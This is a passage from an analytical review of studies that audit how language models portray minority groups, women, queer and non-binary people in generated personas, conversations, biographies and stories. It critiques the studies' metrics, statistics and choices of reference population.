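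Narayanan Venkit and colleagues describe the reduced variety as a form of erasure, because members of a group become interchangeable. They also report that the models' texts about minorities score high on "novelty", and treat this as evidence of exoticism. But their formula defines novelty as the gap between the variety within a group's texts and the variety of the whole collection, so a group whose texts are very similar to one another gets a high score. The five groups' ranking on novelty is the exact reverse of their ranking on diversity, which means the novelty scores only repeat the finding of reduced variety.

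The tone was again flattering. On one sentiment measure, the Hispanic personas averaged 0.81, compared with 0.48 for what Hispanic participants wrote about themselves. In *The Impostor is Among Us* (2025), readers also found ten generated personas more positive and more stereotypical than ten written by specialists in human–computer interaction.

### Queer speakers in everyday conversations

*Unequal Voices* (Ghosal, Gupta and Srikumar, 2025) examines whether models give queer people different topics to talk about, which a difference in vocabulary alone would not show. The texts are role-played conversations and letters of 150 to 250 words, set in everyday situations. The model speaks as, to or about a tenant, patient, employee, student or friend, and the prompt states that person's identity. The revised version covers gpt-oss-120b, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3.5 35B, with 18,600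 texts for each model in each of five settings.

When a friend asks about the holidays, a "cis man" (a man who is not transgender) written by Gemma says he is planning a smaller gathering because his parents are getting old. A "gay man" written by Gemma complains about an aunt who asked if his boyfriend was "just a friend". Either reply would be unremarkable alone, so what matters is how often each kind occurs.

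The prompts used 20 queer identities, such as "trans woman" and "gay man", nine explicitly non-queer ones, such as "straight woman", and the plain words "man", "woman" and "person". The non-queer identities are a useful control because, if naming a sexual orientation or gender identity were enough to make the model emphasize it, a character described as a straight woman would talk about being straight.

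Ghosal and colleagues first removed the identity terms and trained a classifier to guess the group from the remaining words. In the conversations with friends, the classifier recognized 94% of Gemma's queer texts, 83% of the explicitly non-queer ones and 76% of the unspecified ones. For gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 79%, 48% and 34%. Queer texts were easier to recognize than either of the other kinds in nearly every combination of model and setting.

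This comparison is weaker than it looks, because about five-eighths of the identities are queer. A classifier that always answered "queer" would recognize 100% of the queer texts and none of the others. Gemma's figures for the other two groups are far too high for this to explain the whole gap, but the uneven group sizes may explain some of it, especially with gpt-oss-120b.

The second test used software that sorts texts into topics. For each identity group, the researchers calculated what share of the texts fell under each topic, then compared the shares using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

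Topic divergence = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

P and Q are the two groups' topic shares, and M is the average of the two. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which multiplies the first share of each topic by the logarithm of the first share divided by the second, then adds up the results. Suppose 60% of gay characters talk about family conflict and 40% about holiday plans, compared with 10% and 90% of straight characters, and there are no other topics. M is then 35% and 65%. With logarithms to base 2, the two KL terms are 0.19 and 0.24. The divergence between the groups is the average of these terms, 0.21, on a scale from 0 (identical shares) to 1 (no topics in common).

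The divergence between queer and other texts was statistically significant for every model and setting, but with so many texts, even a small difference would be. The measure is also symmetric, so the result would still be 0.21 if the straight characters were the ones preoccupied with family conflict. Topic divergence shows that two groups talk about different things, but not which of them has the narrower range. A researcher would need a measure of variety within each group to find that out, such as the entropy that Nguyen and colleagues calculated for the roles of foreign characters.

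Queer patients' conversations were disproportionately about hormones, transition and sexual health, while other patients had a broader range of complaints. The researchers compare this with "trans broken arm syndrome", in which transgender patients who seek help for a problem unrelated to gender face questions about gender. At work, the characteristic words for Gemma's queer employees included "orientation" and "inclusivity", while those for employees whose group was unspecified included "promotion" and "attendance". In letters of recommendation, the three groups shared many topics, which suggests that models can avoid the pattern.

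Some of the topics don't describe anyone's life. For gpt-oss-120b, one topic that was more common for queer employees than for explicitly non-queer ones has the keywords "openai", "policy" and "comply". Those texts are probably about whether the model was allowed to answer, so the topic shows a difference in treatment but not a narrow portrayal.

Finally, the researchers asked people to guess whether the speaker in each text was queer. They took 204 of the conversations with friends from Gemma and 204 from Llama, half of them with queer speakers, and removed the identity terms. Three annotators who identified as LGBTQ+ rated each text. The researchers then fitted a statistical model that assumes some texts contain no clue, so annotators have to guess at random. By this estimate, 38% of Gemma's queer texts and 74% of Llama's had a recognizable clue, which annotators almost always read correctly.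 These figures hardly changed when the researchers counted "undecided" as "not queer" instead of "queer", but the estimates for non-queer texts were much less stable.

### Why these audits cannot find an omission

Audits that specify identity in the prompt, including these three, fix in advance how often each group appears. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues, for example, recruited extra Native American participants, so 264 of their 1,512 personas (17%) are Native American, regardless of how often the same models would introduce a Native American character unprompted.

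A model may refuse to write a requested character. Cheng and colleagues tested ChatGPT separately, and it refused many prompts. For two of the six wordings, all its answers included the phrase "language model", typically in a statement that it could not describe someone by race. Cheng and colleagues suggest refusal as one alternative to a stereotyped persona, but refusing removes the character along with the stereotype.

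### Present, but in only one kind of story

Narayanan Venkit and colleagues apply the word "erasure" to personas that all belong to the group in question. Qadri, Davani and colleagues (2025) also use the word broadly in *Risks of Cultural Erasure in Large Language Models*. They distinguish erasure by omission, where a culture does not appear, from erasure by simplification, where only one side of it appears. They connect simplification to what the novelist Chimamanda Ngozi Adichie calls a "single story". In Dhingra's narrower usage, simplification would count as stereotyping.

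There is a good argument for the wider use. If every gay man in a set of stories is in conflict with his relatives, then gay men whose main family concern is their aging parents are missing, as completely as Muslim families were from the wedding stories set in Uttar Pradesh. The stories include the group but omit most kinds of people in it. A researcher could count this omission, for instance by recording how many gay characters have a main problem unrelated to being gay.

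Low variety is not enough to support the claim, as Qadri and colleagues' figures illustrate. They asked a model 280 times to recommend a city to someone interested in art, museums, spirituality or a similar subject. Northern Europe appeared in 28% of the answers, always as London. Southern Africa appeared in 4%, always as Cape Town. Northern Africa appeared in only 3%, but with five different cities. Measured by variety, Northern Europe did no better than Southern Africa and worse than Northern Africa, yet few people would conclude that Northern Europe is the region in danger of being forgotten.

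Models tend to write in a narrow range about everyone, so a claim that a group is erased while present needs a comparison group. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants*, compared answers from four 2023 models with those of 3,200 people, covering 16 identities. The models' answers were less varied than people's for every group. The researchers attribute this to training, which rewards a model for predicting the most likely text, so that less common views within a group drop out. If White and straight characters are equally monotonous, the problem is dull writing rather than the treatment of one group. Some evidence suggests that the narrowing is uneven. *Implicit Bias in LLMs* (2025), a survey, describes work by Lee and colleagues in which a model portrayed socially subordinate groups as more uniform than dominant ones, and the diversity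 scores for White and other personas also support this.

Testing the claim also requires human-written text, because real groups may differ in what they talk about. Group members' descriptions of themselves show what a realistic portrayal would contain, while outsiders' imitations show how the instruction affects a human writer, who may assume that an assigned identity such as "gay man" should matter to the answer. Wang and colleagues collected both kinds of text. On questions about what it is like to have a given identity, the models' answers as a person with impaired vision were closer to outsiders' imitations than to self-descriptions in 18 of 24 comparisons. The same was true in 23 of 24 comparisons for answers as a White person, so models can portray even a dominant group as outsiders would. For Black and White men and women, prompting with a name such as Darnell Pierre instead of a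 racial label often brought the answers closer to how members of the group describe themselves.

Even with both comparisons, someone has to decide how much difference is legitimate. Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP*, include a better alternative in their definition of erasure, and point out that the human answers in *A Tale of Two Identities* limit its findings to the United States. Ghosal and colleagues' stated ideal is that queer characters should have the full range of ordinary experience, except where a difference reflects a documented disparity in real lives. They accept, for example, that stories about queer workers in India may include more discrimination, because those workers face more of it.

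That exception is hard to quantify. Researchers can use a survey to learn what share of gay employees have experienced discrimination, but not how often a gay employee would mention it after being called into a supervisor's office. For that, they would need conversations between real people in the same situations, but Ghosal and colleagues compared the models' texts only with each other.

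## Occupational biographies with more women described in the same ways

When an audit's prompts name a group, the naming itself may cause the stereotyped wording. To rule this out, a researcher has to leave identity unspecified, record which identities the model generates, and then examine the wording. *More of the Same* (Mickel, De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2025) did this for gender with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. It measured both who appears and how they are portrayed in the same generated texts, so it is the most direct test of whether a group that appears more often is also portrayed better.

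The prompts covered 63 occupations, such as plumber, nurse and software engineer. Each occupation had two prompts. One asked for "a persona" of someone in the occupation, and the other asked the model to describe such a person as if writing a biography. Each model answered each prompt 100 times, producing 200 texts per occupation and 12,600 in total. For comparison, the researchers also collected texts from prompts that added "who is a woman", "who is a man" or "who is a non-binary person". They call the procedure GAS(P) and presented the study at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. An earlier preprint, from March 2025, does not name the procedure and differs in several other ways.

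### Coding gender from pronouns

A simple program codes the gender of the person in each text. It adds up three totals:

- The female total counts "she", "her", "hers", "herself", "female", "Ms." and "Mrs."
- The male total counts "he", "his", "him", "himself", "male" and "Mr."
- The neutral total counts "they" and "their".

A text counts as non-binary if it contains "nonbinary", "non-binary" or "they/them" and its neutral total is higher than the other two combined. If it contains none of these terms, the program ignores the neutral total and labels the text female or male, depending on which total is larger. A biography of a surgeon whose patients are often referred to as "they" therefore counts as a woman's if "she" and "her" outnumber "he" and "his". If a text contains one of the terms but fails the non-binary test, it counts as female or male only if that total is higher than the other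 two combined. The program discards everything else, including texts without any gendered words.

The rule discarded 19.5% of GPT-3.5's texts, 5.7% of GPT-4o-mini's and 1.8% of Llama's. Mickel and colleagues checked it on texts from the prompts that named a gender, and it coded more than 99.6% of them correctly. That test is fairly easy, because a model prompted with "who is a woman" will nearly always write "she".

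### More women, but not in every trade

On average, women outnumbered men in all three models' texts and exceeded their share of the American workforce. GPT-4o-mini and Llama often made women the majority even in occupations where most real workers are men, while GPT-3.5 more often gave women a small share of these jobs. However, workers in some manual jobs (carpenters, plumbers, janitors and technicians) were about as likely to be men as before.

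The models also did not add men to occupations that women dominate. The published standard errors for therapists, receptionists, nurses, nutritionists, hygienists, dietitians and secretaries are zero in all three models. This means that every coded text about each of these jobs had the same gender, presumably female. A minority of real nurses are men, so the models apparently left out male nurses.

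The other standard errors are too small. Mickel and colleagues report that all of them are below 0.003 and conclude that each percentage is accurate to about one point, but their figures match a calculation that divides by the number of texts instead of its square root. For a share of 50% in 200 texts, the correct standard error is √(0.25 ÷ 200), or 3.5 percentage points. The share for a single occupation could easily be off by seven points, although this hardly affects the pattern across 63 occupations.

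Earlier research had found that language models tended to put men in male-dominated jobs. Mickel and colleagues suspect that developers have since intervened to raise the number of women, but OpenAI has not disclosed how it trained GPT-4o-mini. In a footnote to the preprint, Mickel and colleagues say they believe, based on personal communication, that developers already knew women had become the majority.

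### Zero non-binary characters

GPT-3.5 and Llama produced no non-binary characters in any occupation. GPT-4o-mini produced none in 35 of the 63 occupations. Mickel and colleagues put the non-binary share of the American population at 1.6%, and GPT-4o-mini exceeded that share in only 12 occupations. In the remaining 16, one to three of the 200 texts had a non-binary character.

A zero for one occupation is weak evidence. If 1.6% of a model's characters were non-binary, the chance of finding none in n independent texts would be:

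Chance of zero = (1 − 0.016)ⁿ

| Texts | Non-binary characters expected | Chance of finding none |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (one prompt for one occupation) | 1.6 | 20% |
| 200 (both prompts for one occupation) | 3.2 | 4% |
| 12,600 (both prompts for all 63 occupations) | 202 | less than 1 in 10⁸⁸ |

At a true rate of 1.6%, two or three of the 63 occupations would be expected to have no non-binary characters by chance alone, so a zero for pharmacists does not show that the model avoids non-binary pharmacists in particular. Chance cannot explain 35 zeros, though, let alone 63. The evidence is clearest when the occupations are pooled, because about 200 non-binary characters would be expected and none appear. The 1.6% comes from a Pew Research Center survey and appears to cover everyone whose gender differs from their sex assigned at birth, including transgender men and women, so the non-binary share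 may be lower. At 1%, the expected number is still 126.

Pooling establishes that texts meeting the coding rule occur at a rate far below 1.6%. The rule requires an explicit term, so it excludes a biography that calls its subject "they" throughout but never uses the word "non-binary". The validation could not reveal this problem because it used texts whose prompts contained the words "non-binary person", which a model usually repeats.

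How much this matters depends on the number of discarded texts. Even if all of Llama's discarded texts concerned non-binary people, its share would be only 1.8%, so Llama almost certainly falls short of the reference. GPT-3.5 would reach the reference if one in 12 of its discarded texts concerned non-binary people. Shieh and colleagues, who treated singular "they" as a gendered word, found that non-binary characters made up 3.9% of ChatGPT 3.5's classroom stories. They used different prompts and a different version of the model, but the coding rule for "they" could explain much of the gap between 3.9% and zero.

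### Calibrating the marked words

To compare how the texts describe women and men, Mickel and colleagues kept only occupations in which each gender made up at least 10% of the texts. They then generated more texts until they had at least 100 per gender for each prompt, which took about 1,000 texts per prompt on average. Fewer than 36 of the 63 occupations qualified for any model, and none of the three models produced enough non-binary characters to include. The portrayal results therefore don't cover male nurses or any other group that the models rarely wrote about.

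The researchers next found the marked words for each gender, separately for each occupation. If they had pooled the occupations, "doctor" might have counted as a women's word only because the models wrote more doctors as women.

They adapted the statistic from *Marked Personas*, which had tended to flag common words. Among female software engineers, for instance, "been" and "being" counted as marked. The first change was to the prior, which now mixes the generated texts with the Brown corpus, a standard collection of American English:

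Prior count of a word = α × count in generated texts + (1 − α) × count in the Brown corpus

The second change adjusts the size of the prior for each gender, using a list of common words such as "the":

r = C × (common words in the prior ÷ common words in that gender's texts)

a = uses of the word in that gender's texts + (prior count ÷ r)

The researchers chose the constant C by trial. The rest of the calculation is broadly the same as before, with a for one gender and the equivalent b for the other. Suppose C is 0.1 and there are 100,000 common words in the prior, 10,000 in the women's texts and 8,000 in the men's. Then r is 1 for women and 1.25 for men, so the prior counts are used in full for women and at 80% for men. Each gender's prior is proportional to how much text it has, so a difference in length is less likely to look like a difference in wording.

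The researchers chose α by reading lists of marked words for software engineers and looking for a value that removed common words and names but kept differences related to gender. This makes the lists easier to interpret, but the number of gendered words then depends partly on the tuning. The chosen value also removed some informative words, such as "children" from the list for male software engineers.

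### The distance and the bias score

For each occupation, there are now four lists of marked words, two from the open-ended prompts and two from the prompts that named a gender. The bias score tests whether the unprompted lists resemble the prompted ones. It uses Word2Vec, a program that gives words with similar uses similar lists of numbers. The distance from a set of words C to a set T is:

CH(C, T) = average over the words c in C of the smallest value of (1 − cosine similarity of c and t) among the words t in T

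The formula averages the distance from each word in C to its closest match in T. The result ranges from 0, when every word in C has an exact match, to 2. Mickel and colleagues call the formula the "subset similarity metric" in the preprint and use its established name, "Chamfer distance", in the NeurIPS version. The preprint's name is confusing because the value rises as the sets become less similar.

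The Subset Representational Bias Score for a set S of unprompted words is then:

Bias score = CH(S, words for prompted women) − CH(S, words for prompted men)

A negative score means the words are closer to those for prompted women, and a positive score means they are closer to those for prompted men. In an invented example, the unprompted list for women has two words.

| Word marked for unprompted women | Distance to closest word for prompted women | Distance to closest word for prompted men |
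|---|---|---|
| advocate | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| technical | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Average | 0.65 | 0.75 |

The score is 0.65 − 0.75 = −0.10. It is negative even though "technical" is closer to the men's list, because the score describes the list as a whole. Pronouns play no part, since the researchers removed them first. (Anyone who recomputes the score should follow this definition. The published pseudocode divides the running total after every word, which would give nearly all the weight to the last one.)

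### Gendered wording without a gendered prompt

When the prompt named no gender, the words used for women were consistently closer to those used for prompted women, and the men's scores were higher. Averaged over occupations, the difference between women's and men's scores was statistically significant for every model, with t-statistics between 11.8 and 14.3 in absolute value. Chance differences between the women's and men's texts would be unlikely to follow the prompted pattern so regularly, so naming a gender in the prompt does not explain the pattern.

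The length of the lists is unlikely to explain it either. If the list for prompted women is longer, it has more candidates for a close match, which shifts all the scores towards women. But the women's and men's scores for an occupation use the same two prompted lists, so both shift in the same direction.

The score doesn't measure how large the differences are. With hundreds of texts, a word can count as marked even if it is only somewhat more common for one gender, and the formula ignores how often the word appears. Two of the published GPT-3.5 biographies describe a brilliant surgeon called Sarah who is a "trailblazer". The one whose prompt named her gender adds that she broke barriers as a woman in a male-dominated profession, while the other indicates her gender only through pronouns. A model could mention gender ten times as often when the prompt names it and still get a strongly negative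 score for women whose gender the prompt didn't name.

To see what the differences were about, Mickel and colleagues had an algorithm sort the marked words into 1,500 clusters of similar words. In 89.7% of the clusters, the words were at least 50% more prevalent for one gender. A high share was to be expected, because the clusters contained only words that had already distinguished the genders. The more useful result is that 30 lopsided clusters recur in at least three occupations for every model, most of them with words more prevalent for women. The women's clusters include words such as "empathy", "yoga", "passion", "inspire", "awards", "diversity" and "advocate". One of the men's includes "sports" and "basketball".

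### Did the difference grow between models?

In the preprint, Mickel and colleagues report that the resemblance between unprompted and prompted words was stronger in GPT-4o-mini than in GPT-3.5, and conclude that the newer model "has amplified" gender bias. For software engineers, cooks and chefs, the score doubled for both genders. In the NeurIPS version, they repeat the finding but write that the change "may have amplified" the bias, and they add significance tests, with p-values of 0.034 for women and 0.037 for men.

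| | First preprint | NeurIPS version |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the distance | Subset similarity metric | Chamfer distance |
| Weight of generated texts in the prior (α) | 25% | 15% |
| How the researchers grouped marked words | By hand, into categories from social science | By algorithm, into 1,500 clusters |
| GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o-mini | Bias "has amplified" | Bias "may have amplified" |

The softer wording is justified. Both p-values are just below 0.05, and neither would be significant after correcting for two tests. The set of qualifying occupations also differs from model to model. A doubling can be tiny in absolute terms, such as a change in score from −0.02 to −0.04.

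List length is a greater problem here than in the comparison of women with men, because each model has its own prompted lists. In the published examples, GPT-4o-mini's biography is much longer than GPT-3.5's. The statistic can detect more words in longer texts, which lengthens the lists and changes the distances even if the portrayals stay the same. The result is best read as a somewhat closer match between prompted and unprompted wording, not as evidence that GPT-4o-mini describes women and men more differently than GPT-3.5 did.

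### Whether more women means more stereotypes

Mickel and colleagues argue that writing about women more often can make matters worse, because if models still describe them in the same stereotyped ways, people will read more stereotypes about women. The conclusion follows from multiplying the number of women by the rate of stereotyping, but this leaves out what happens to the men.

Suppose two models each write 100 biographies of engineers. In both sets, 40% of the women are advocates for diversity and 40% of the men play video games.

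| | Model with 30 women | Model with 60 women |
|---|---|---|
| Women who are advocates | 12 | 24 |
| Other women | 18 | 36 |
| Men who play video games | 28 | 16 |
| Other men | 42 | 24 |

The number of stereotyped women doubles, as the argument predicts, but so does the number of other women, as with the invented models A and B. Stereotyped men fall from 28 to 16, so the total stays at 40 stereotyped engineers. The argument works only if the harm from more stereotypes about women outweighs the benefit of more women described without stereotypes and fewer stereotypes about men. That may be true, but it depends on how the biographies affect readers, which the study didn't test. The 40% is also invented. The researchers report in how many occupations a cluster was significant but not what share of the women's biographies contained its words, so nobody can calculate the real increase from the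 published results.

It is also unclear whether the wording is harmful. *Marked Personas* had already raised this problem about compliments, and it is more acute here because much of the wording more common in women's biographies concerns achievement, such as references to awards and prestigious institutions. Mickel and colleagues connect this to the "meritocracy myth", the idea that success comes mainly from individual effort, which hides the obstacles that women face. But if men's biographies had mentioned awards more often, an auditor could have called that a stereotype too, with at least as much reason. The score would have been the same size either way, because it measures differences in wording, not their meaning.

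*Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (2025) defines representational harm more strictly, as the entrenchment of a harmful social hierarchy. By that definition, "yoga" in a biography is harmful only if it helps keep women in a lower position. The case for harm is stronger for "diversity" and "advocate", because women are under pressure to do their organizations' diversity work, according to research that Mickel and colleagues cite. If biographies repeatedly show female engineers doing this work and male engineers writing code, they could make that division look natural.

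Some of the differences contradict the usual stereotypes. In the preprint, Mickel and colleagues found that words about family were more often marked for men, and they suggest that a developer may have tried to correct the opposite pattern. They also found that words about appearance were more often marked for women. But in Llama's prompted and unprompted texts about software engineers, taken together, the words marked for men include "beard", "jeans" and "hoodies".

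The two versions also suggest different ideal results. In the NeurIPS version, Mickel and colleagues write that they would not expect significant differences to persist if developers had dealt with the bias, which suggests a target of zero difference. In the preprint, they warn against using the scores to "game" equal treatment regardless of context, and note that removing differences between groups can erase the history of inequality. A biography of a female firefighter that never mentions that her profession is male-dominated would improve the score but might be less truthful. They also say that nobody should take their results as a reason to avoid reducing bias.

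### Rebalancing stories with the model's own explanations

The companies disclose little, so we cannot tell from the three models what happens to portrayal when somebody deliberately raises a count. In a well-known attempt that failed in 2024, Google's Gemini produced pictures of America's Founding Fathers that viewers perceived as Black, Asian or Indigenous. Mickel and colleagues suggest that the developers may have changed who appeared without considering the context.

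Dimgba, Oba and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigation of Gender and Ethnicity Bias in AI-Generated Stories through Model Explanations*, tested an intervention on stories directly. They asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4 Turbo for 24 stories at a time about meeting people who work in each of 25 occupational groups. There were three kinds of request:

- The plain request asked for every character to have an ethnicity and a gender but left the choice to the model.
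- The "baseline" request also asked for "an equal and balanced proportion of ethnicities and genders".
- For the third request, the researchers counted the characters from the plain request, showed the model the result and asked it to explain the imbalance. They then asked for new stories with equal proportions and included the explanation in the prompt.

The third method, Bias Analysis and Mitigation through Explanation (BAME), had a target of 50% women and 50% men, and 25% each for characters of European, African, Asian or Pacific, and Hispanic or Latino descent. The coding put Middle Eastern characters in the Asian group. The target included no share for non-binary or Native American characters, so a model could get a perfect score without including any.

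Gender was already close to balanced overall, with 51.5% women in each model's plain stories, but there were imbalances within occupations. The next table shows how many of the 25 occupational groups had exactly 12 women and 12 men.

| Model | Plain request | Baseline request | With the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11 | 16 | 21 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 8 | 21 | 17 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 10 | 11 | 8 |

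The explanation helped only Claude. Simply asking for balance worked better for Llama, and GPT-4 Turbo wrote more women than men in 17 of the 25 groups. Even the plain requests produced exactly even splits more often than chance would, since 24 independent coin tosses come out even only 16% of the time. When a model writes 24 stories in one reply, the characters it has already written can influence the next ones. This can't happen when 24 people each ask for one story, so these results may not carry over to ordinary use.

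The explanations seemed to do more for ethnicity. With the plain request, the models over-represented characters of Asian or Pacific descent and under-represented those of African and Hispanic descent. Dimgba and colleagues measured the gap by the total variation distance:

Total variation distance = ½ × sum over groups of |observed share − target share|

This is the share of characters who would have to change group to meet the target. For GPT-4 Turbo it fell from 23.5% to 20.3%, or from about 5.6 to 4.9 characters in each batch of 24. Claude and Llama improved more. Across the eight groups formed by combining ethnicity and gender, the representation ratios in Llama's stories ranged from 0.6 to 1.8 with the baseline request and from 0.85 to 1.3 with the explanation.

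It is unclear whether the explanation caused the improvement. Unlike the baseline prompt, the third prompt also asked for balanced genders "within each ethnicity", which is what the eight groups measure. The explanations often mentioned which groups had appeared too often, so the model may have been responding to the counts. Dimgba and colleagues report that the explanations never contradicted the stories, but the models received the counts before writing the explanations.

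The researchers paid much less attention to portrayal. They read 1,200 stories and rated how well each one followed the prompt and held together, but a coherent story can still stereotype its characters. They also collected the words that described the characters. In the plain stories, Claude's Asian and Pacific characters often "explained" and "discussed" things, while in the rebalanced ones they "implemented", "optimized" and "led". Dimgba and colleagues see this as a shift towards agency, but they did not test whether the difference between ethnic groups had shrunk. If everybody's verbs became more forceful, the groups may differ as much as before. The stories were also only one to three sentences long, which left little wording to compare.

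The published samples give some reason for doubt. One of Llama's five plain stories about food workers is about Juan, a Mexican baker who makes excellent croissants. In the five rebalanced stories, a Mexican-American baker makes empanadas, Rohan owns an Indian-inspired food truck, and a Nigerian caterer is known for her jollof rice. An African American woman named Jamal, usually a man's name, cooks fried chicken and waffles at a soul food restaurant.

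## What a count is compared with, shown on personas for 41 occupations

Dimgba and colleagues set a target of 25% for each of four ethnic groups. Stories that met this target would have far too many Asian characters and far too few White ones compared with the American workforce. *Race and Gender in LLM-Generated Personas* (van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues, 2025), an audit of 41 occupations, uses that workforce as its reference distribution.

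The researchers asked four models to "generate a profile" for a worker in each occupation "in the United States". The models were OpenAI's GPT-4, Google's Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 from China and Mistral Medium from France. Each profile had seven fields, including name, gender, ethnicity and a short biography, so nobody had to infer the worker's ethnicity. Three of the models wrote 10,000 profiles per occupation and DeepSeek wrote 1,000, each in a fresh conversation. These add up to about 1.27 million profiles, although the paper gives a total of over 1.5 million. The researchers then compared each group's share of the profiles with 2023 figures from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics.

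| Group | Average difference over the 41 occupations | Difference in a typical occupation |
|---|---|---|
| White | −31 points | −32.1 points |
| Black | −9 points | −10.8 points |
| Hispanic | +17 points | +9.4 points |
| Asian | +12 points | +3.4 points |

For the last column, the researchers fitted a curve that predicts a group's share of the personas from its real share of each occupation, then read the curve at the group's median real share. The two columns differ most for Hispanic and Asian workers because a few extreme occupations pull up their averages. For example, about 97% of Mistral's biologists were Asian, compared with 9.8% of real biologists. When the researchers fitted a separate curve for each model, only Gemini had too many Asian workers in a typical occupation. In the other three, the Asian share was about three or four percentage points too low, even though it was 12 points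 too high on average over all models and occupations.

In all four models, nearly all the housekeepers were Hispanic, about 48 points more than the real share of 51.9%. Black workers were underrepresented by about 11 points in a typical occupation in every model, while the figure for White workers ranged from 18 points (DeepSeek) to 44 (Gemini). Neither the developer's country nor the developer's grade in a published safety index predicted the size of the differences.

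The curve for Black workers is nearly flat because their share of the personas is close to zero in almost every occupation, which Van der Linden and colleagues call near-erasure. The researchers' scheme counts a flat curve as "stereotype reduction", because the group's share of the personas rises less steeply than its real share. Black workers appeared mainly in a few jobs such as security guard and bus driver, where they make up 36% and 33% of the actual workforce.

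### Why nine points can be a larger loss than 31

Percentage-point differences and representation ratios rank the same results differently. The ratios in the next table are approximate because they come from applying the average differences to each group's share of the whole American workforce. The last row assumes that no persona is Native American.

| Group | Share of workforce | Difference | Ratio |
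|---|---|---|---|
| White | 76.5% | −31 points | 0.59 |
| Black | 12.8% | −9 points | 0.30 |
| Hispanic | 18.8% | +17 points | 1.9 |
| Asian | 6.9% | +12 points | 2.7 |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | about 1% | −1 point | 0 |

White workers appear about two-fifths less often than expected, and Black workers appear 70% less often. In percentage points, however, the White shortfall is more than three times the Black shortfall, and the total absence of Native Americans is the smallest difference in the table. A group's shortfall in points cannot exceed its reference share, so a ranking by points puts a small group near the bottom even when it is omitted completely.

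Ratios have the opposite weakness. If a group's share rises from 1% to 3%, the ratio is 3, although only two characters in 100 have changed. A small error in a small reference share can also change the ratio a lot. The Bureau of Labor Statistics gets its figures from a monthly survey of about 60,000 households, which includes few members of any small occupation. Its 2023 table lists Asian people as 0.0% of the country's 50,000 actors, so a single Asian actor among the personas would produce an infinite ratio. If an auditor publishes both shares, readers can calculate either measure and see how much it depends on a small number.

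### One label for a persona, two for many workers

Part of the White shortfall comes from how the bureau counts Hispanic people in the reference figures. It treats Hispanic ethnicity as separate from race, so the 89% of Hispanic people in the labour force who are also White count in both groups. Fewer than 1% of the personas had more than one label, so a Hispanic persona almost never counted as White.

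The effect can be large. The bureau's figures for housekeepers are 74.0% White, 51.9% Hispanic, 16.1% Black and 4.3% Asian, which add up to 146.3%. If a model produced housekeepers in exactly the real proportions but labelled every Hispanic one only as Hispanic, about 28% would be labelled White. The comparison would then show a 46-point shortfall of White housekeepers, even though the set was accurate.

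In the workforce as a whole, the same labelling would create a White shortfall of about 17 points. The effect may be smaller in the 41 occupations, where the four average differences add up to −11 points. They would add up to about zero if both sets of shares came to 100%. Between a third and a half of the 31 points therefore probably comes from how the groups are defined. The Black shortfall hardly changes, because only 5% of Hispanic people in the labour force are Black.

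### Why the result reverses the one from 2023

Even after this correction, White workers are under-represented in these personas, whereas White characters were over-represented in the 2023 stories. The choice of reference doesn't explain the reversal. If the average White share in the 41 occupations is close to the national one, about 45% of the personas were White, which is below the 59% that Shieh and colleagues used as their reference and far below the 71–84% they found in the stories.

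The models are newer, and their developers may have trained them to include more minorities. But one of the four is GPT-4, and ChatGPT 4 was among the models that over-represented White characters in 2023. This is only weak evidence against the explanation, because OpenAI released several versions of GPT-4.

The way of recording race also changed. Fractional counting counts most of each Sarah or John as White, while each persona has an ethnicity field that the model must fill in. A model that has to state an ethnicity may choose a minority one more often than it would give a story character a name distinctive of a minority group. Researchers could test this by coding the same personas twice, once by name and once by stated ethnicity, but van der Linden and colleagues did not analyse the names.

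Another set of personas suggests that models don't underrepresent White people simply because they are writing personas or stating each persona's race. *The Personality Trap* (Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues, 2026) gave five models 826 sets of answers to a 24-question personality test. For each set, the model had to imagine a person who would answer that way and state the person's race, gender, religion and other attributes. White people made up 99% of GPT-4o's personas, at least 99% of those from two Llama models, 89% of GPT-3.5's and 62% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's.

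The prompts may explain the difference. A personality test contains no information about race, so the model defaults to the kind of person it is most likely to generate. An occupation can evoke associations about who does the job, which would fit the Hispanic housekeepers and Asian biologists. This explanation is plausible but untested, because the two studies used different models as well as different prompts.

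### Many non-binary people, no Muslims

The other attributes in Amidei and colleagues' data show that a model can over-represent one minority while omitting another. About 29% of GPT-4o's personas were non-binary, roughly 18 times the 1.6% that Mickel and colleagues used as a reference, but only 0.05% were Black. None of the five models produced a Muslim or Jewish persona in the main experiment, which the researchers repeated ten times. A religion with a 1% share would have had about 413 followers among the 41,300 personas. Of GPT-4o's personas, 85% were agnostic.

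An auditor who counted only gender identity would find GPT-4o unusually inclusive, and one who counted only religion or race would find the reverse. Averaging the attributes into one diversity score would hide both results.

Even for women, how far a count is from the expected share depends on the reference. The test answers came from an earlier simulation of a student sample that was 79% female, but the models saw only the answers. Women were 26% of GPT-4o's personas, about half their share of the general population and a third of their share of the simulated students. They were 88% of Claude's personas, and Llama 3.2 3B produced only men.

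A high count isn't necessarily good for the group either. When the researchers changed the answers to give the highest possible score for psychoticism, a trait associated with aggression and antisocial behaviour, the non-binary share rose to 89% for GPT-4o and 97% for Claude. Amidei and colleagues know of no research linking the trait to being LGBTQ+ and worry that the models treat these identities as a sign of disorder. A milder explanation is that the models may associate non-binary people with unconventional views, since some of the questions behind the score are about whether marriage is old-fashioned and whether the person prefers their own way to the rules. Even in that case, a stereotype would have raised the count.

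### One occupation, three references

The models over-represent Hispanic housekeepers whichever reference is used. Nearly 100% of their housekeeper personas are Hispanic, which is about twice the Hispanic share of real housekeepers, four times an equal share among four groups, and six times the Hispanic share of the American population aged 25 and over. The choice of reference matters more when results are less extreme.

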